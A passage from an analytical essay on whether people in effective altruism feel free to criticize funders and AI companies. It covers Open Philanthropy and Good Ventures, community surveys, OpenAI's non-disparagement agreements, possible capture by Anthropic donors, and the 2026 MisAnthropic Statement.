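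His case for publishing quickly is less persuasive on accuracy. Kaufman said he had never meant his proposal for situations like this one, and that the real question was how to make sure the accusations were true. By one account, someone close to the story supplied evidence against one of the statements two hours before the scheduled publication, though not enough to disprove it. A forum member suggested that Pace should have given Nonlinear exactly one week, promised to read what it sent, and then decided for himself whether to change anything. A fixed deadline would have limited the delay Habryka feared, but it would not have protected the sources during that week.

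Charity reviewers have another reason not to warn charities in advance. *Request for Guidance*, a forum post about negative reviews, points out that a charity that is warned can alter or remove evidence before anyone else sees it. The post concedes that nobody knows how often this happens.

The forum's moderators encourage critics to offer a right of reply but don't require it. They accept that a critic may reasonably skip it if contacting the target would in practice prevent the post. They also offer to contact the target on the critic's behalf, which is close to what Gooen wanted from an intermediary.

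### Elmore's case against too much criticism

Gooen had said that bad criticism tires readers and crowds out good criticism. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, went much further in *Criticism is sanctified in EA* (2024), arguing that the movement protects people who criticize and punishes people who do things. Effective altruists compare charities by what they achieve for their cost, and she wanted them to judge criticism the same way.

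Criticism takes time to answer even when it is wrong, and correct criticism can still not be worth the distraction from someone's main work. It also hurts, and a person under attack feels an urgent need to respond, which Elmore called the "hot spikies". Answering criticism looks virtuous, but nobody sees the grant application or partnership that a discouraged person gave up. She added that some critics may simply want to keep a newcomer off their territory.

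The silence calculation leaves out this drawback because it assumes that nobody objects to sound projects. Suppose instead that an informed person objects to a flawed project with probability 0.3 and to a sound one with probability 0.2. One objection then raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to only 60%. A project leader who stops work over every objection will often do so unnecessarily.

The commenter titotal replied that EA has no equivalent of peer review or professional fact-checking, so it relies on readers to point out errors, and errors that nobody challenges can influence millions of dollars of spending. Lorenzo Buonanno answered that higher standards might produce more criticism. He cited Omega, an anonymous account that had stopped reviewing AI safety organizations partly because people assumed bad faith, and the Happier Lives Institute, which had stopped criticizing GiveWell partly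 because of personal attacks. Moskovitz, a major funder, had also said that he wrote less on the forum because of how people there responded, and would "choose to be less legible instead".

A commenter called sapphire thought the movement had too little criticism of powerful people and too much of everyone else, and that the total amount was the wrong thing to argue about. When sapphire applied to the FTX Future Fund, the fund raised concerns about very unlikely harms from the project while FTX was running an enormous fraud. This comment is more useful than Elmore's general complaint because sapphire specified where more criticism would help. It also fits Elmore's argument, because a flaw in a major funder can do far more damage than a flaw in a small project.

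Another participant, ethai, believed that critics gain so much social standing that nobody can criticize them, but declined to give examples because the critics had more standing than ethai did. This reluctance is a small example of the discomfort Gooen described. Ben Millwood disagreed with ethai, saying that the most prestigious people he could think of had all got there by doing things. He suspected that EA looks so critical on the forum because most criticism happens there and most other work doesn't.

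### Employers and contracts

Some people hesitate to criticize because of their employer. In early 2024 a researcher called Saulius said that managers at Rethink Priorities had reprimanded him over an email to Open Philanthropy. He had written that he didn't think EAs should fund many researchers on wild animal welfare because the area wasn't very promising. A funder would want to know this, but it could cost his employer money. The reprimand he described came from his employer, not from a funder.

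This incident led Grilo to ask people how much pressure they felt not to contradict their employers. Grilo had publicly questioned the work of his own organization, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, several times. He thought it would have preferred him not to, but he had no trouble renewing his contract. Habryka, who also helped manage a grant fund, said he could easily tell one researcher's opinion from an organization's position. If other funders can do the same, employers have less to fear from candid staff than they may think.

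A contract can deter employees from criticizing their employer even when a manager's displeasure might not. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement promising never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologized and said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

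Gooen's post doesn't cover contracts. He wrote about people who imagine what might happen if they speak, whereas OpenAI's former employees had the consequences in writing. If all ten people in the silence calculation have signed such an agreement and keep to it, an outsider learns nothing from their silence, and the chance of a flaw stays at 50%. The secrecy clause made this worse because outsiders didn't know to discount the silence.

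### What the surveys measured

Larger surveys from this period cover satisfaction, trust and deference. The biggest, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, drew on responses from 1,312 people in December 2022. Of these, 58% said FTX's collapse had given them concerns about the organizations that run and fund the movement, such as Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and 48% said the same about those organizations' leaders. About 31% had substantially lost trust in EA public figures or leadership. Large majorities still tended to trust the three organizations named in the survey, and Open Philanthropy scored highest.

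The most engaged respondents trusted Open Philanthropy more than other respondents did. This may be because they know it better, or because it shares their views and funds their work. Neither explanation shows whether they would feel safe criticizing it. Rethink Priorities also warned that its sample leaned toward engaged members and may have missed people who had already left in anger.

The smaller follow-up that began in December 2023 found average satisfaction of 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 a year earlier. Trust in Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly. Some respondents cited groupthink and unwarranted deference as reasons for their dissatisfaction. Of the whole sample, 31% said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. They were probably holding back with the public, and this may reflect their judgment of the brand more than fear.

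Before the Meta Coordination Forum, a 2023 gathering of leaders who work on building the movement, the organizers sent the invitees an anonymous survey, and 23 of 45 answered. One question asked how much their organization ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities, from 1 for no deference to 7 for total deference. The average was 4.4 for Open Philanthropy and 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a separate survey with 41 responses, three people listed too little diversity of funders, or too much reliance on Open Philanthropy, among the mistakes they feared the movement was making.

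An average of 4.4 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and half the invitees didn't answer. An organization might defer to a funder because it respects the funder's research, needs the money, or fears an argument. But if several organizations take their priorities from one funder, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because, like people who share a fear, they aren't judging independently.

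None of these surveys reports an answer to Gooen's question about which groups people feel comfortable criticizing. Grilo's form came closest, but it covered only respondents' own managers and employers.

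## Criticism of funders and AI companies, late 2024 to December 2026

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, posted a note on the EA Forum to correct what he considered misconceptions about his team's funding. He said, among other things, that the team was happy to work with people highly critical of Open Philanthropy. Habryka replied that this seemed true, but that grantees also had to worry about Good Ventures.

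For years the distinction between Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Good Ventures, hardly mattered, because Good Ventures approved almost every grant Open Philanthropy recommended. According to Habryka, Good Ventures had since withdrawn from many areas, and trust between the two organizations had partly broken down. His best guess was that Good Ventures was much less tolerant of critics than Open Philanthropy was. He thought publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a recommended grant was approved, while criticizing Open Philanthropy was much less risky.

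Habryka gave no example of a critic whom Good Ventures had turned down, but the exchange showed that Good Ventures can have preferences that grantees don't hear about. Muehlhauser's note didn't mention Good Ventures. When a commenter asked whether that was significant, Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures had told his organization some time earlier that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He thought this should change few people's plans, since his team had found other donors for such work and mainly lacked good proposals. Habryka was confident that most readers of the original note had got the wrong idea.

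He also suspected that Good Ventures' opinions would influence Open Philanthropy's own judgments, because an adviser can't keep disagreeing with its main donor for long. If he is right, a critic's project may never reach Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff would find it a little less promising, and nobody could cite a refusal as evidence.

Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much of the giving influenced by Open Philanthropy came from Good Ventures. Habryka said 95% or more. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team, and pointed to a fund that had raised most of its money from other donors. Habryka estimated that those donors were giving the fund about $20 million a year, and he credited Open Philanthropy with $10 million of that. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year, so Open Philanthropy would need about three such funds every year to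 bring the outside share to 5%. He conceded that the share could be substantially higher in AI governance. An AI policy researcher may therefore depend on Good Ventures less than the overall figure suggests.

### What a list of critics can show

Some readers doubted that people paid by Open Philanthropy ever criticized AI companies. Muehlhauser replied with a list of staff and grantees who had. A colleague had compiled about 30 links, mostly to posts on X from 18 accounts. The list also included a report card on AI companies that several grantees had helped grade, and an open letter, signed by several grantees, asking the companies to let employees warn the public about risks. After Habryka questioned some of the names, Muehlhauser withdrew two Vox journalists, including Kelsey Piper, because Open Philanthropy had never funded their section.

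The list disproves the claim that nobody with Open Philanthropy's money criticizes AI companies. It can't show how many people kept quiet, because Muehlhauser called it a convenience sample, meaning that his colleague gathered whatever examples were easy to find. Suppose that 200 staff and grantees have a serious complaint about an AI company. If 10% of them voice it, there are 20 critics to find. If 60% do, there are 120, but someone who stops searching after 20 names will come back with a list of the same length. Picking 40 of the 200 at random and looking up what each had published would separate the two cases, since it would turn up about 4 critics in one and 24 in the other. (These figures are invented. A real study would also have to find out who had a complaint in the first place, which means asking them in private.)

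The people on the list had criticized AI companies, whereas Gooen and Habryka were worried about criticism of funders. A grantee might often criticize OpenAI without ever criticizing Moskovitz. It would be more informative to know what happened to the 16 remaining account holders when their grants came up for renewal.

### Gooen on what the funder and the community expect

Gooen returned to the subject in 2025, in a series of forum comments about Open Philanthropy's relationship with effective altruists. Open Philanthropy seemed to him to treat the relationship as a set of transactions. For example, it might give a local group $20,000 if it expected more than that in value from members who went on to useful jobs. Many effective altruists saw the movement as a community whose members would look out for one another, and they assumed their main funder did too. Gooen had met a few people who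 felt betrayed by the movement, and he thought this confusion was one reason.

People who hold these two views value criticism differently. Someone who cares about a community's long-term health has reason to want its faults exposed. Gooen suggested that a funder mainly interested in recruiting AI safety researchers may care more that members aren't too annoying with their criticisms. A funder could have this preference without being vindictive.

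A commenter writing from the funder's side replied that accountability was difficult in both directions. The funder could withhold money only after the fact, and doing so would badly damage its reputation in the community. It couldn't have stopped Bankman-Fried from going on podcasts. Gooen agreed that this lay outside the funder's responsibility, but said that many people were uncomfortable discussing the relationship openly. He repeated that a member who upsets a funder and later gets no grant can't tell whether the two are connected. Open Philanthropy's staff can also discuss such matters privately among themselves, while members mostly have a public forum. Gooen said this was one of the reasons his own comments were so long and careful, which was much like the behavior his essay had described.

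He added a problem that the 2023 essay had left out. Before FTX failed, he assumed that the movement's leaders had vetted the Future Fund. He wrote that he later learned Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept its distance, partly because it regarded the fund as a competitor. The Centre for Effective Altruism took FTX's money and had once had Bankman-Fried on its board, so it was in no position to investigate. As far as Gooen could tell, nobody had been responsible for vetting FTX. Surveys and intermediaries wouldn't have solved this, because people who aren't afraid to speak may still say nothing if they believe somebody else has checked.

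An employee of the Centre who runs the forum was more reassuring, saying that nobody at Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder of such work, had ever asked them to change the forum. The employee warned that the Centre might be a special case, since its chief executive used to work at Open Philanthropy. Gooen thought both organizations had improved over the previous few years.

### Money from Anthropic

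While Gooen was asking for more funders, the wealth of the AI company Anthropic's co-founders was growing. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated each pledge at roughly $5.4 billion and all seven at $37.8 billion, assuming that each co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company and that it was worth $380 billion, its valuation that February. The total was nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth.

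It soon went out of date. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If the co-founders still owned 1.8% each, the pledges would be worth 7 × 0.8 × 0.018 × $1.5 trillion, or about $150 billion. The real figure is probably lower, because issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages. Employees may add a good deal. Transformer judged that dozens of them, and perhaps hundreds, have almost certainly promised at least 10% of their income to effective charities. None of these pledges is legally binding.

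Much of the money is likely to go to causes that effective altruists favor. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. He led the February 2026 revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The revised policy recommends that outside bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky pointed out that this could be difficult because Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

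In an essay that spring, a forum member argued that such donations could protect Anthropic even if nobody asked for protection, threatened a grantee or disliked one. Donors give to work they believe in. People who work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company should build advanced AI, so they will tend to fund research that helps such a company. Groups that want to stop or legally restrict it will receive less and hire fewer people. A commenter added that the process starts with hiring, since people who think Anthropic shouldn't exist seldom apply to work there.

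Under the essay's definition, an organization is captured once its funding has weakened its ability to publish findings that would hurt the funder, whether or not it has any such findings. A field can therefore be captured even if its researchers are honest and its donors generous. But the definition is hard to apply, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an organization could publish such findings if it has never had any to publish.

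The author therefore made predictions for the next five years. If the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares should grow to more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The author would admit to being wrong if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the money and the nonprofits' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. These tests overlap, because Anthropic's donors could supply 45% of the money and outside sources 55%, which would meet the funding condition in both. Slow growth among the groups that want limits would also be ambiguous, because donors might have good reasons to think those groups' work is ineffective.

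Several things could weaken the effect. The essay's author acknowledged that Anthropic's staff hold diverse views, and that some may well be critical of the policy revision and some may even fund groups close to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Employees of drug companies often donate to critics of the industry. Governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur have also begun funding AI safety work.

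The new donors might make criticism of the old ones easier. RobertM's argument for speaking up depended on there being several funders, so that one funder's refusal would stand out. A researcher with a grant from an Anthropic co-founder risks less by annoying Moskovitz. The same researcher has more reason to go easy on Anthropic, so the new money may change whom researchers are afraid to criticize without making them less afraid. The benefit also depends on donors deciding separately. Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy, invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. If most of the Anthropic donors accept, applicants will face the same grantmakers as before.

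Nonprofits have prepared for this unevenly. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Transformer also has a stake in the subject, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, as it disclosed. It nevertheless printed Elmore's accusation that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her organization, PauseAI US, "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore lost out from that refusal, and a funder that simply thought her campaign was a poor use of money would also have refused.

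### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, activists and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety promises and lobbying for rules that would benefit it. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

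The organizer was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose executive director is Dan Hendrycks. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said the center had "joined" a coalition, but six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in its newsletter that it had led the effort. About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026), and more than 1,000 by November 24.

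Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories agree on little else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, also signed. Muehlhauser's colleague had listed Casper's posts among examples of grantees criticizing AI companies.

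More specifically, the Center charged that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic said it made the February change because a company that holds back alone gives ground to less responsible competitors. A spokesperson had also defended the company in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives", saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Good safeguards would answer part of the case against the company, but not the complaint that it is racing to build something it considers dangerous.

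According to the news aggregator Digg's summary, Hendrycks also said that AI safety groups that hadn't signed the statement supported it privately but feared for their relationships or funding if they signed. If that is accurate, it is what one would expect from Gooen's essay, with an AI company and its future donors in the place of Open Philanthropy. But the summary is secondhand and names no groups, so readers can't check the claim with them.

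The list of names partly fits his claim. In March, Transformer had named PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable as groups unlikely to receive much of Anthropic's money. Leaders of all three signed, as did leaders of the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaign for strict limits on AI. The names published on the first day include nobody identified with METR, Epoch AI or FAR AI, which have more to lose. But the groups with little hope of Anthropic's money also disagree with Anthropic most, and they would have signed whether or not anyone else was afraid.

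METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, so fear of losing such donations can't easily explain why its name is missing. It might worry about losing access to the models it tests, or it might think an evaluator shouldn't campaign against a company it may have to evaluate.

The wording gave other groups honest reasons not to sign. A signatory had to accept every charge, including the race to build self-improving AI, the lobbying and the "reckless attempt to amass power". A researcher could believe that Anthropic is moving dangerously fast and still think its motives are decent. Another might consider OpenAI worse and object to singling out Anthropic just before its share sale.

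Hendrycks was better placed than most people to hear why groups declined, since his organization was asking for signatures. But he also stood to benefit if the statement seemed more popular than its list of signatories suggested. The people who turned him down had a reason to be polite, since it is easier to tell an organizer that you agree but can't risk signing than to say that you think the statement is unfair.
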